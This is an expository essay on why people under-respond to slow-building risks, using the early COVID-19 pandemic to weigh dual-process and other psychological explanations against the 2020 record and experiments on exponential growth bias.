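# Why people under-respond to slow-building risks: intuition, analysis and the early COVID-19 pandemic

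## What under-responding means, and what was known in early 2020

A slow-building risk is a danger whose early signs are small, uncertain or distant compared with the harm it may later cause. People under-respond to such a risk when they do less than its probability and size justified, given what was known at the time. The early months of the COVID-19 pandemic are a much-discussed example. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an international review body, called February 2020 a "lost month" (Medical Xpress, 2021).

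According to the dual-process account, a common explanation of the delay, people judge danger through both intuition and deliberate analysis. Intuition is fast and automatic, and draws on association, experience and feeling. Analysis is slow and effortful, and uses rules, numbers and probabilities. On this account, people respond strongly by intuition to immediate, visible dangers. They can understand growth and probability through analysis, but it rarely moves them to act. Testing this explanation requires a standard for how much response was enough and a record of what people could have known when they made their choices.

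### Three kinds of slow-building risk

Slow-building risks differ in how the danger develops, and so in the reason they give people to stay calm.

In gradual change, a quantity shifts by small steps over years or decades. Kunreuther and Slovic, who study risk and decision-making, give an example in *Learning from the COVID-19 Pandemic to Address Climate Change*. Carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii rose from 315 parts per million in 1958 to 414 in February 2020. They describe the rise as exponential, but a 31 percent increase over six decades is gradual in the everyday sense, because no single year looks very different from the one before.

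A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If it starts small, the increases are trivial for a long time and then become enormous, even though the underlying process has not changed.

Rare, sudden events such as major floods and earthquakes follow long quiet intervals in which there may be nothing to observe, but exposure often builds up in the meantime. Kunreuther and Slovic report that the population of Florida's hurricane-prone counties grew from 3.7 million in 1980 to 9.8 million in 2018. They also note that people tend to underestimate a threat when they have had no recent loss from it.

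Once COVID-19 had begun to spread, it grew exponentially. Pandemics in general are more like rare, sudden events, with influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. A government deciding in 2015 whether to stockpile masks therefore faced a different problem from one looking at a few dozen cases in February 2020.

### Doubling time and the American case count

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in a fixed time, called the doubling time, however large it gets. King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, point out that exponential growth need not be fast. They give the example of an empty Olympic swimming pool into which someone puts one drop of water, then doubles the number of drops every ten seconds. The pool overflows after six minutes, but at five minutes it is only about 1.5 percent full.

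If a count grows from N₁ to N₂ over t days, its doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁). In the United States, 70 people had tested positive by 29 February 2020 and 188,049 by 31 March, according to the New York Times data that Kunreuther and Slovic use. The count grew almost 2,700-fold in 31 days, doubling about 11.4 times, or once every 2.7 days. Steady doubling would put the count at about 3,600 in the middle of March, while a straight line between the two dates would put it at about 94,000. People tend to see such growth as closer to a straight line than it is, which psychologists call exponential growth bias.

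The figure of 2.7 days overstates how fast the virus itself was spreading, because testing expanded during the same weeks. Until 27 February, American testing criteria covered only close contacts of confirmed cases and people who had recently travelled to China. In *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020) fitted a simulation of the epidemic to reported deaths and estimated that surveillance detected 1.5 percent of locally acquired symptomatic infections on 24 February and 17.6 percent on 12 March. That rise alone would account for about three and a half doublings of the case count. Without those, the count would have doubled roughly every four days.

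That correction is rough because the intervals around both detection estimates are extremely wide, and not everyone accepts that the national count was badly distorted. Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*, used simulated epidemics to show that growth looks too fast when the share of cases detected is rising, but they judged that the national American estimate for early March was probably unbiased. Deaths are a useful check because they depend less on who could get a test. Silverman, Hupert and Washburne (2020), in *Using influenza surveillance networks to estimate state-specific prevalence of SARS-CoV-2*, found that new American deaths doubled about every three days during March. A doubling time of three to four days is therefore a safer estimate for the epidemic than 2.7 days.

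### Why visible harm came late

Deaths are a better measure of growth than early case counts, but they reveal it late, because a person who dies of COVID-19 caught it weeks before. Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, put the time from infection to symptoms at 4.2 days. Jombart, van Zandvoort and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the number of COVID-19 cases from recently reported deaths*, used an average of 15 days from symptoms to death. Together, these make about 19 days from infection to death, not counting any delay in reporting. With a doubling time of three days, infections grow about eightyfold in that interval.

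Jombart and colleagues estimated how many cases a place that has reported none is likely to have when its first death occurs. If the disease kills 2 percent of those who fall ill, one death means that, on average, about 50 people became ill at around the same time. Those people have since had two weeks to infect others. When each case infects two more, the median estimate is 276 cases on the day of the first death, with half of the simulations between 93 and 780. When each case infects three more, the median is 964.

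The United States was in this position on a national scale. By 12 March it had 1,514 reported cases and 39 reported deaths from local transmission. Perkins and colleagues estimated a median of about 108,700 infections by that date, with a range from about a thousand to 14 million. They also estimated that infections that had already occurred would cause a further 827 deaths, again with a very wide range. Nothing done on 13 March could have prevented those infections, however many there were. Waiting for the first local cases would not have helped a town much either. In *Estimating the undetected emergence of COVID-19 in the US*, Javan, Fox and Meyers (2023) calculated in retrospect that counties with a single reported case by 16 March had on average a 71 percent chance of an undetected epidemic.

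### When a response counts as too small

If action has to come before the harm is visible, it has to come while the harm is uncertain, and some precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary. A simple rule, often called the cost-loss rule, gives the point at which a precaution is still worth its price. Let p be the probability of the harm, L its size, e the share of it that the action would prevent, and C the cost of the action. Acting pays when

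p × L × e > C.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, the harm would cost 50, and the precaution would prevent half of it. Then acting is worthwhile whenever p is above 1 / (50 × 0.5), which is 4 percent. Someone who faced ten such dangers, each with a probability of 10 percent, and acted every time would spend 10 units and save 25 on average. Acting would be right each time, even though on average nine of the ten precautions would be false alarms, that is, precautions against a harm that would not have come.

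The rule applies to each measure separately, so "should the government have acted?" is too broad a question. With the same harm of 50 units, a step that costs 0.02 units and prevents a twentieth of the damage is worth taking at any probability above 0.8 percent. Ordering test kits or checking hospital supplies may be a step of this sort, but closing every school is not. A person could reasonably favour ordering test kits and oppose closing schools on the same day with the same forecast.

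The simple version compares acting now with never acting, but real decision makers can also wait and learn more. Waiting makes sense when new evidence comes quickly and the action will work as well next week. During exponential growth, the action often becomes less effective. If infections double every three days, waiting ten days means about ten times as many infections, and measures such as tracing the contacts of each case stop being practical. If e falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in that time, the threshold in the example rises from 4 percent to 20 percent, so the case for that measure may weaken even as the evidence grows stronger.

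Careful people can still disagree about p, L and C, so a charge of under-response is convincing only if it holds across the range of values that were reasonable at the time.

### Wrong forecasts and wrong decisions

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is. A decision also depends on how bad each outcome would be. So a person can correctly forecast that a disaster probably won't happen and still be wrong to do nothing. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, a Slate Star Codex blog essay about the pandemic, argues that in February 2020 the scale of the pandemic was hard to predict, but a 10 percent chance of catastrophe was already enough to justify strong measures, and the mistake was waiting for proof.

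The essay's other case is the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned about it and quoted an official American projection of a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000. Slate Star Codex still considers the warning sound because it gave people reason to prepare for something that might happen. The warnings may also have helped contain the disease. Precautions are hard to judge because a false alarm and a success can look alike afterwards.

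By the same reasoning, some people who did nothing made a reasonable decision. In the worked example, a probability of 2 percent is below the threshold, so doing nothing is the right choice, even though disaster will follow one time in fifty. A bad outcome therefore does not show that the decision was bad. People who know that the pandemic came will find it difficult to recall how uncertain it looked, and will pick out the warnings that proved correct from among those that did not. It is fairer to judge a decision by what was public on the day it was made.

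### The public record, January to mid-March 2020

Much of that record consists of notices that the World Health Organization issued or logged day by day (WHO, 2020). The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020) describes the first American measures, and *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread* (Chinazzi et al.) gives the date of Wuhan's closure.

| Date | What became public | Source |
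|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO's China office picks up a notice from Wuhan's health commission about cases of "viral pneumonia" | WHO |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese media report the first death | WHO |
| 13 January | Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China | WHO |
| 14 January | WHO relays a preliminary Chinese finding of "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission", but calls limited transmission "certainly possible" | WHO |
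| 21 January | WHO's regional office confirms "at least some human-to-human transmission"; the United States reports its first case | WHO |
| 23 January | China imposes a travel quarantine on Wuhan | Chinazzi et al. |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international public health emergency, with 98 cases and no deaths outside China | WHO |
| 31 January | The United States declares a public health emergency and suspends entry for most foreigners who were recently in mainland China | Congressional Research Service |
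| 4 February | WHO's Director-General urges countries to use a "window of opportunity", with 176 cases outside China | WHO |
| 24 February | A joint WHO-China mission warns that much of the world is "not yet ready, in mindset and materially" | WHO |
| 7 March | Confirmed cases worldwide pass 100,000 | WHO |
| 11 March | WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic | WHO |
| 13 March | The United States declares a national emergency | Perkins and colleagues |

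Estimates of growth were also public. *Real-time nowcast and forecast on the extent of the Wuhan CoV outbreak* (Leung and Wu, 2020), presented at a media conference in Hong Kong on 27 January, estimated that Wuhan had about 43,600 infections and that the number was doubling every 6.2 days. Four days later, *Nowcasting and forecasting the potential domestic and international spread* (Wu, Leung and Leung, 2020) inferred that epidemics were probably already growing exponentially in several other large Chinese cities.

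It was less clear what these estimates meant for the rest of the world. In *Pattern of early human-to-human transmission of Wuhan 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*, published on 30 January, Riou and Althaus (2020) estimated that each infected person passed the virus to about 2.2 others, enough for sustained spread, and left open "the possibility for pandemic circulation". They also wrote that the data were too scarce for reliable forecasts. To them, the new virus seemed similar to SARS, the coronavirus that had caused more than 8,000 cases in 2002 and 2003 before health authorities contained it. A week earlier, WHO's emergency committee had split evenly on whether to advise declaring an emergency, partly because it lacked information. At the end of January, a careful reader had grounds to consider a pandemic a serious possibility but far from certain.

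By early March, the growth outside China was clear from the case counts. Chinazzi et al. cite 176 cases on 4 February and more than 10,566 by 3 March. The count doubled about every 4.7 days, though wider testing probably contributed here too.

Hindsight misleads most about the speed of the early spread. In later work with more detailed data, Sanche and colleagues put Wuhan's early doubling time at 2.3 to 3.3 days, less than half the first estimates. Some faster estimates had circulated earlier. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence*, from March 2020, lists two preprints with doubling times of 2.9 to 4.6 days, compared with 6.4 to 7.4 days in the three studies published in journals. An official who started from the 70 American cases of 29 February and applied Leung and Wu's doubling time of 6.2 days would have expected five doublings by the end of March, or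 2,240 cases. The actual count reached 188,049. Even at that slower rate, unchecked spread would have turned 70 cases into more than 71,000 by 1 May.

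## The theory: evolved threat detection and deliberate analysis

The main texts of the dual-process account appeared long before COVID-19 and discuss gambles, nuclear power and climate change. They criticize a model common in economics, in which a person facing a risk estimates how bad and how likely each outcome is, then combines the two, much as the cost-loss rule does. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) objected that this model leaves out what people feel while deciding.

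### Feelings and calculations

Economists had already accounted for emotions that people expect to feel later, such as regret at a bad choice, because those can be counted among the choice's consequences. Loewenstein and colleagues focused on the fear, dread or worry that people feel while choosing. They proposed that these feelings depend partly on a person's estimate of the danger and partly on things that a careful estimate would ignore, such as how easily the person can picture the harm. Feeling and calculation usually agree, but Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when they conflict, feeling often decides what the person does.

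Evolved threat detection and deliberate analysis differ most clearly in how they respond to probability. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20 or a possible electric shock. As the chance rose from 1 to 99 percent, the amount people would pay rose from $1 to $18 for the loss, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock. This is probably because people picture the shock the same way whatever its odds. If the same holds for pandemics, someone who vividly pictures an overflowing hospital may react more strongly to a 1 percent chance of one than someone without that picture does to a 50 percent chance.

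Fear also rises as a danger gets closer in time. Welch offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 refused. When the time came, six of the nine backed out, and none of the 49 changed their minds. The numbers are small, but a second version of the experiment gives some evidence that fear was the cause. Some students first watched two minutes of the horror film *The Shining*, which contained no information about the risks of telling a joke. Of these students, 6 percent volunteered, compared with 33 percent of those who had not watched the clip.

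Slovic, Finucane and colleagues developed a similar view in *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (2004). They use the word "affect" for the feeling that something is good or bad, and they consider it mostly useful because it is quick and because numbers mean little to people without it. In one of their examples, people supported buying airport safety equipment more strongly when they read that it would save 98 percent of 150 lives at risk than when they read that it would save 150 lives. The first option saves fewer lives, but people can easily see that 98 percent is close to the best possible result, while 150 is hard to place on any scale. Early pandemic figures were also hard to judge. At the end of January, few readers could have had a sense of whether 98 cases outside China was a lot.

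### Weber's three claims

Elke Weber, who co-wrote *Risk as Feelings*, later applied the theory to climate change, a slow-building risk. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) tries to explain why most people worried so little about it. She claims that feelings, above all negative ones, drive protective action; that personal experience of harm produces these feelings more effectively than statistics do; and that the feelings depend on features of a hazard other than its probability or size.

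Some of Weber's evidence that worry drives action comes from cases where people stop acting too soon. In the early 1990s she found that farmers who were concerned about global warming tended to change their production methods, change how they priced their crops or lobby the government, but rarely did more than one of these. She thinks the first step eased their worry and so removed the motive for a second, although much of the danger remained. Farmers may instead have picked the one measure worth its cost. Fear can also push people away from protection. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study at a state fair in which visitors who saw the most frightening film about lung cancer smoked less afterwards but were also less willing to have an X-ray.

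Weber compares experience with statistics through the example of parents and doctors who disagree about a childhood vaccine. Parents read that about 1 child in 14,000 will have a seizure, and some decide against it. Doctors know the same figure but are calmer because they also remember thousands of vaccinations without a seizure. According to Weber, people who learn from experience keep adjusting their impression of a risk and give the latest outcomes the most weight. She and others studied this pattern with decks of cards. People therefore give a rare harm too little weight most of the time, because it has not happened lately, and too much just after it happens. In February 2020, most people outside Asia could remember several new viruses in the news, none of which had harmed them.

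The claim about hazard features rests on surveys in which people rated dozens of dangers on many qualities. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable and catastrophic, such as nuclear accidents. They are also uneasy about hazards that are new, poorly understood, hard to detect or slow to show their effects. Weber argues that climate change does not frighten people much because they see it as gradual, well known and partly under their control, as when someone in Florida thinks they could always move to Vancouver.

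A new coronavirus fits this argument less well. It was invisible, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic, so the same surveys suggest it would cause considerable alarm. Delay is especially hard to account for, because a delay before harm appears makes a risk seem more unknown in the surveys but reduces fear in Welch's experiment and in Weber's own argument about climate change. To predict how people would respond to the news from Wuhan, a psychologist would need to know which effect is stronger, and neither Weber nor Loewenstein and colleagues settle that.

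Weber also claims that when the affective and analytic systems disagree, the affective one "usually prevails". Her example is a phobia, in which people know their avoidance does them no good but cannot stop. She treats climate change as another such disagreement, in which people conclude that there is danger but do not feel afraid. But a phobia involves a strong feeling that overpowers judgement, and people who are calm about climate change have no such feeling. People can act on judgement without fear, as they do when they floss or save for retirement, so the phobia example does not explain why those who are calm about climate change fail to act on theirs.

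The account therefore also has to assume that analysis motivates people only weakly unless some feeling supports it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex who understood a card game and wanted to win, but kept returning to the decks that bankrupted them. These patients lacked the bodily arousal that other players showed before a risky draw. The researchers concede that such damage may impair other abilities too, and that the same patients would have done better than everyone else if the risky decks had paid more on average. The assumption is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that strong fear can override judgement.

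### Fears that evolution may have prepared

The evolutionary part of the theory is meant to explain why people react emotionally to some dangers and not others. In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (2001), Öhman and Mineka proposed that humans and other mammals have a fear module, a set of brain processes that natural selection shaped to deal with dangers that recurred over millions of years. They describe it as automatic, hard to control consciously, and much more easily triggered by some things than by others. They also think it has its own circuits, centred on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain.

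The best evidence for evolved threat detection comes from studies of learning. As Loewenstein and colleagues recount, Öhman found that people learned to fear pictures of snakes and spiders more readily than pictures of flowers and mushrooms. Mineka and her colleagues found that cage-raised rhesus monkeys, which at first showed no fear of snakes, became afraid of them almost at once after seeing a wild-reared monkey react to a snake with fear. They did not become afraid of flowers after watching a tape in which a monkey appeared to react the same way to a flower.

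These experiments support the idea that some fears are easier to learn than others, but they cannot show which ancestral conditions made them so. Extending the idea to modern dangers is even more speculative. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people feel little fear of guns, cars and cigarettes because evolution has not prepared them to, and they find it "tempting" to explain weak public concern about global warming in a similar way. Guns are a doubtful example, because Fox, Griggs and Mouchlianitis (2007) found in *The Detection of Fear-Relevant Stimuli* that people picked out pictures of guns about as quickly as pictures of snakes. This suggests that learning within one lifetime can also produce fast threat detection.

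The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert made a broader argument in a newspaper column about global warming, which he reprinted on his blog as *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). He argues that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features: they are intentional, morally offensive, imminent and sudden. He notes that anthrax killed almost no one in a typical year while influenza killed 250,000 to 500,000 people, and says anthrax worried people more because someone has to send it. To illustrate how people miss gradual change, he says no one would notice if a refrigerator's hum rose in pitch over several weeks. In a later interview, part of NPR's *Why Climate Change Threats Don't Trigger An Immediate Response From Human Brains*, he again stressed that people react most to threats from other agents.

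Gilbert's column gives examples but no data. It also does not fit well with the laboratory work, because common examples of evolved fears, such as heights and enclosed spaces, involve neither intention nor immorality. The evidence is strongest for imminence. The researcher Monat told people they would receive an electric shock in 1, 3 or 12 minutes. The shorter the wait, the faster their hearts beat and the more anxious they said they were.

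COVID-19 had no villain and broke no moral rule. Because it spread exponentially, its growth seemed gradual at first and abrupt later. If Gilbert's list is right, we would expect most people outside China to have paid the virus little attention in February and a great deal by the end of March.

### An infection without visible signs

Infectious disease also threatened human ancestors, and some psychologists think that people have a separate set of defences against it, which Mark Schaller named the behavioural immune system. Signs of infection in others, such as sores, coughing or a bad smell, make people feel disgusted and want to keep away. A missed infection could be fatal, while keeping away from a healthy person usually does little harm. Under the cost-loss rule, such a system should produce many false alarms, and it seems to, since people also avoid others with harmless birthmarks.

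Schaller, Miller and colleagues (2010) found that seeing signs of disease can also affect the immune system. In *Mere Visual Perception of Other People's Disease Symptoms Facilitates a More Aggressive Immune Response*, they showed people photographs of others with visible symptoms and took blood before and after. Afterwards, the viewers' white blood cells reacted more strongly to bacterial material than those of people who had seen photographs of guns. However, the defences against disease are not very accurate. In *Sounds of Sickness* (2020), Michalak, Sng and colleagues played recordings of coughs and sneezes, and listeners could not reliably tell which came from people with an infection. Natural selection is a reasonable explanation for disgust at signs of disease, but it remains an inference because no one can study our ancestors directly.

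An infection that spreads before symptoms appear gives these defences almost nothing to detect, because the infectious person still looks and sounds well. He, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Dynamics in Viral Shedding and Transmissibility of COVID-19*, estimated that 44 percent of infections passed on by people who developed symptoms occurred before those symptoms began. When symptoms came, they often resembled a cold or influenza, which are common in February and which most people tolerate in others. A commuter in New York or London that month could not have told a dangerous carriage from an ordinary one by sight, sound or smell.

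People who had never seen a COVID-19 patient could still have learned to fear the disease from other people, as Mineka's monkeys learned to fear snakes by watching other monkeys. Photographs of empty streets in Wuhan, masks on a train or a colleague stocking up on food might each have frightened them. But this works only if somebody else is visibly afraid first. Where officials and neighbours carried on as usual, people could learn to stay calm in the same way.

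### How separate intuition and analysis are

The theory assumes that intuition and analysis can give different answers about the same danger, and that people can switch between them. Both assumptions are disputed. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) criticises what he calls exclusivity, the idea that only deliberation can produce certain answers.

In one standard problem, people choose a tray to draw a marble from and win a prize if the marble is red. The small tray has 1 red marble among 10, and the large tray has 9 among 100. The small tray gives the better chance, 10 percent rather than 9, but people often choose the large one because it holds more red marbles. The traditional explanation is that intuition responds to the number of red marbles and only deliberation compares proportions. To test such explanations, researchers ask people for an immediate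 answer, often while they are also memorising something, and then give them time to reconsider. People who finished with the correct answer had often given it straight away. If the traditional explanation were right, most of them would have started with the wrong one.

De Neys also cites Lawson, Larrick and Soll, who limited people's ability to deliberate on a wide range of such problems and found that accuracy fell only from 62 to 52 percent. He acknowledges that no experiment can rule out that people in a hurry still deliberate a little.

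His other objection is that no one has explained well what switches deliberation on. A common proposal is that the analytic system starts when its answer conflicts with the intuitive one. But the system can't detect that conflict until it has worked out its own answer, which means it is already running. A third system that compared the two answers would have the same problem. If both systems ran all the time, nothing would need to be switched on, but intuition would no longer save effort as it is supposed to.

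De Neys proposes instead that intuition itself produces competing answers, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and that people start to deliberate when the strengths are close. As a possible measure of uncertainty he gives

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|,

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions. Deliberation begins when U passes a threshold. Suppose that in February 2020 someone has the intuition "this is like flu" with a strength of 0.8 and the intuition "this will keep doubling" with a strength of 0.2. Then U is 0.4, and if the threshold is 0.7 the person never stops to think. An epidemiologist's training might raise the second intuition to 0.7, which makes U 0.9 and starts deliberation. These numbers are invented, but they show how the explanation changes. The person in the example fails to act because growth is unfamiliar to their intuition, and their analysis never comes into it.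 De Neys adds that people who do deliberate may use the time to look for reasons to keep their first answer.

Some dual-process theorists reply that they gave up strict exclusivity long ago. In a standard defence of the theory, Evans and Stanovich (2013) distinguish the two kinds of thinking by whether they need working memory, the limited store that holds information in mind during a task. On this view, intuition is often fast and prone to error, but neither trait defines it, so intuition can be right and analysis wrong. De Neys's evidence may also be compatible with a weaker form of exclusivity, in which intuition can generate both answers but people need deliberation to choose reliably between them.

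Defenders have a stronger reply when it comes to fear. *Automatic threat processing shows evidence of exclusivity* (2023), a commentary on De Neys's article, argues that he drew on too narrow a range of psychology and that the automatic processing of threats has capacities of its own. Low, Butterfill and Michael make a similar case about how people work out what others are thinking in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*. De Neys's evidence comes mainly from logic puzzles, moral dilemmas and decisions about sharing money, and people may be able to grasp a proportion intuitively without being able to feel afraid of it.

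Later experiments on reasoning have mostly made the two kinds of thinking look more alike. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* suggests that people can pick up the logical structure of a problem through fast processing. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) gave 128 people 60 choices between two shares, with predictions from four experts of differing reliability. They told about half the participants to decide quickly and intuitively, and the rest to take their time. Most people in both groups behaved as though they were weighing all the evidence together until it formed a coherent picture, and few seemed to follow step-by-step rules. Deliberation improved their choices without changing how they made them. Similarly, *Old Wine in a New Bottle*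 describes a brain-imaging study in which intuitive and deliberate judgements of facial expressions activated shared networks.

If these results hold, the idea that two systems compete for control is probably wrong, at least for reasoning tasks. Much of the explanation of the delay could still be right, because it depends mainly on fear responding more to near and vivid harm than to probability. The experiments with electric shocks support this, whether one mechanism or two produces the response.

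### Gist instead of calculation

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory, a more radical alternative because it treats intuition as the more mature way of thinking. In this theory, people store information in two forms at once. Verbatim memory keeps the exact wording or number, such as a 2 percent death rate. Gist is the meaning a person takes from it, such as "this could kill my father". People rely more on gist as they get older and more experienced.

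Reyna often cites Russian roulette. Most adults would refuse to play for any sum of money, without thinking about it. Someone who weighs the one-in-six chance of death against the prize is reasoning in more detail and is in more danger. A study of adolescents' sexual risk-taking, *Explaining Contradictory Relations Between Risk Perception and Risk Taking* (Mills, Reyna and Estrada, 2008), gives this some support. Adolescents who endorsed simple principles, such as "better to be safe than sorry", took fewer risks. Those who gave higher estimates of their own risk tended to take more, probably because the estimates reflected what they were already doing. The evidence is correlational, so it does not show that the principles protected anyone.

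Fuzzy-trace theory suggests how careful arithmetic could have misled people in early 2020. By 29 February, 70 Americans had tested positive, or about one in every 4.7 million people. Someone who considered only that figure would have concluded, correctly even with a large allowance for missed cases, that a stranger on the bus was very unlikely to be infected. Someone with the gist that epidemics start small and multiply could have begun preparing without any arithmetic. But "it's just a flu" is also a gist, and a person who holds it does nothing. The theory therefore predicts behavior only if researchers identify people's gists before looking at how they acted.

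### What the dual-process account predicts

If the theory is right, concern in early 2020 followed visible harm nearby more closely than it followed statistics on case growth. A first local death or a friend's illness should have worried people more than another doubling of cases elsewhere. The theory would be weakened if large numbers of people took precautions early, when they had seen only the statistics. This prediction is hard to test because local deaths, government orders and heavy news coverage often came in the same week.

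The theory also predicts that people who habitually reflect acted earlier than others. Weber expects education and technical training to make people give more weight to statistics, and she partly attributes climate scientists' concern to this. Psychologists often measure reflection with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. If people who solve such puzzles took precautions no earlier than others did, the theory would lose one of its main supports.

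The theory also predicts that people will overreact once harm is vivid, keeping up precautions even where the risk is low, because fear responds weakly to probability. Precautions that barely differed between high-risk and low-risk activities would be better evidence of this than severe measures. Severity alone is not enough, because a severe measure may have been justified at the time.

Psychologists have used the same theory to explain panic. Loewenstein and colleagues describe public scares in which a vivid case causes fear, which makes the danger seem more likely and so causes more fear. In 2020 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited probability neglect to warn that people might fear the virus too much. If a theory can explain both calm and panic after the event, neither is evidence for it. To test this theory fairly, researchers have to specify in advance what people could see and when.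 For most places outside Asia, the theory then implies calm through February and strong but poorly directed fear from about the middle of March.

Surveys could also contradict the account's link between feeling and action if they showed that people were very worried in February and did nothing, or that they took disruptive precautions without much worry. The account also requires that people analyzed the risk correctly but didn't act on their analysis. If officials and commentators studied the numbers and concluded that the danger was small, their analysis was wrong, and that error is enough to explain their calm without a lack of fear.

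### Rival explanations

The delay also has explanations that need no special theory of fear, the simplest being poor information. If American surveillance missed nearly all local infections in late February, as Perkins and colleagues estimated, people who responded sensibly to the official count would have done far too little.

People also look to one another when deciding how to react. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two people secretly instructed to ignore it. Conformity can therefore hold people back even when a danger is immediate and visible, the kind that threat detection responds to.

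A person may also understand the danger but not act because most of the harm would fall on others. In the earlier example of the cost-loss rule, the precaution was worthwhile at any probability above 4 percent. If only 5 of the 50 units of harm would fall on the person taking the precaution, it is worthwhile to that person only above 40 percent. A healthy 25-year-old deciding whether to cancel a party was in roughly this position.

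Officials also have an incentive to wait. They may take the blame alone if they close schools before any local death and the epidemic never comes, but they can share the blame if they wait as long as everyone else and it does. When nine in ten justified precautions turn out to be false alarms, officials who take them will usually look wrong, even if every decision was correct given what they knew.

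Several of these causes may have operated together, but they lead to different expectations about who moved first and what made them move.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Dual-process account | People with the same information act at different times, depending on how near and vivid the harm is to them |
| Poor information | Precautions rise soon after better figures appear, before any local harm |
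| Conformity | People act when their neighbours, colleagues or officials do, whatever they privately believe |
| Costs that fall on others | People at high personal risk act early, and people at low risk wait even when they understand the danger |
| Institutional incentives | Officials voice more concern in private than in public, and those with less to lose from a false alarm act sooner |

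## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Experiments since the 1970s suggest that many people never understand exponential growth. When asked to estimate how far an exponentially growing quantity will rise, most people guess too low, and some do so even with plenty of time, a calculator and payment for accuracy. The dual-process account, by contrast, assumes that people can understand exponential growth by analysing it, but that this understanding does not motivate them.

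### The 1970s experiments

Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, illustrated how hard exponential growth is to believe with an index that stands at 3 in 1971 and at 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the next four years. Each value is about 2.7 times the last, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026.

People do sense that a series like this curves upwards. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarise a 1975 experiment in which people continued such series at a steady rate of growth, but with an exponent typically less than a fifth of the true one. Someone who used exactly a fifth would continue the index from 148 to only about 400 in 1980. Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more data points did not help.

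Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made much smaller errors when the numbers fell instead of rising. About a quarter of those who saw numbers rather than a graph continued the falling series correctly. The errors may be smaller because the next value of a falling series has to lie between zero and the last one, which leaves less room for error.

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue patterns of dots on a graph. Participants continued straight lines accurately but placed exponential curves too low when the dots were scattered, as real case counts are.

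### A model with one parameter

The economists Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, proposed a model in which a single number, α, measures how accurately a person perceives compounding. They wrote it for savings, but it works equally well for infections. If N people are infected and the total grows by a fraction i each day, a person with accuracy α expects the total after T days to be

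N × [(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT].

When α is 1, the second term disappears and the person compounds correctly. When α is 0, the formula becomes N × (1 + iT), a straight line with the same number of new infections every day. For values in between, the person estimates as though only part of each day's growth compounded.

Suppose that 974 people are infected and the total grows by 26 percent a day, which doubles it every three days.

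| Day | α = 0 (straight line) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,730 | 1,790 | 1,950 |
| 10 | 3,510 | 4,570 | 9,820 |
| 20 | 6,040 | 13,800 | 99,100 |
| 30 | 8,570 | 41,900 | 999,000 |

After three days, a straight-line forecast is only 11 percent too low, so a person who thinks this way gets little warning of the mistake. After thirty days, the true total is about 117 times the forecast. Even someone with an α of 0.5 expects only 4 percent of the true total by then.

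### Growth rates and doubling times

The figures of 974 cases and 26 percent come from an experiment reported in *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021). It took place on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and most of its shops. The participants were students at Swiss universities, most of them studying law, medicine or architecture. The researchers excluded students of science, engineering and mathematics, and asked the rest for intuitive answers without a calculator.

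One group of 116 students saw the growth rate given as a daily percentage, and another group of 111 saw it given as a doubling time. Both groups estimated the number of infections after 30 days, once for fast growth and once for slow growth. They also estimated how many infections the country would avoid if hand-washing and distancing reduced growth from the fast rate to the slow rate from the start.

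| Question | Correct answer | Median when told the growth rate | Median when told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | 999,253 or 997,376 | 15,000 (90% of students too low) | 256,000 (67% too low) |
| Slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | 12,923 or 13,105 | 5,000 (65% too low) | 15,000 (41% too low) |
| Infections avoided by slowing growth | 986,330 or 984,271 | 8,600 (94% too low) | 82,000 (87% too low) |

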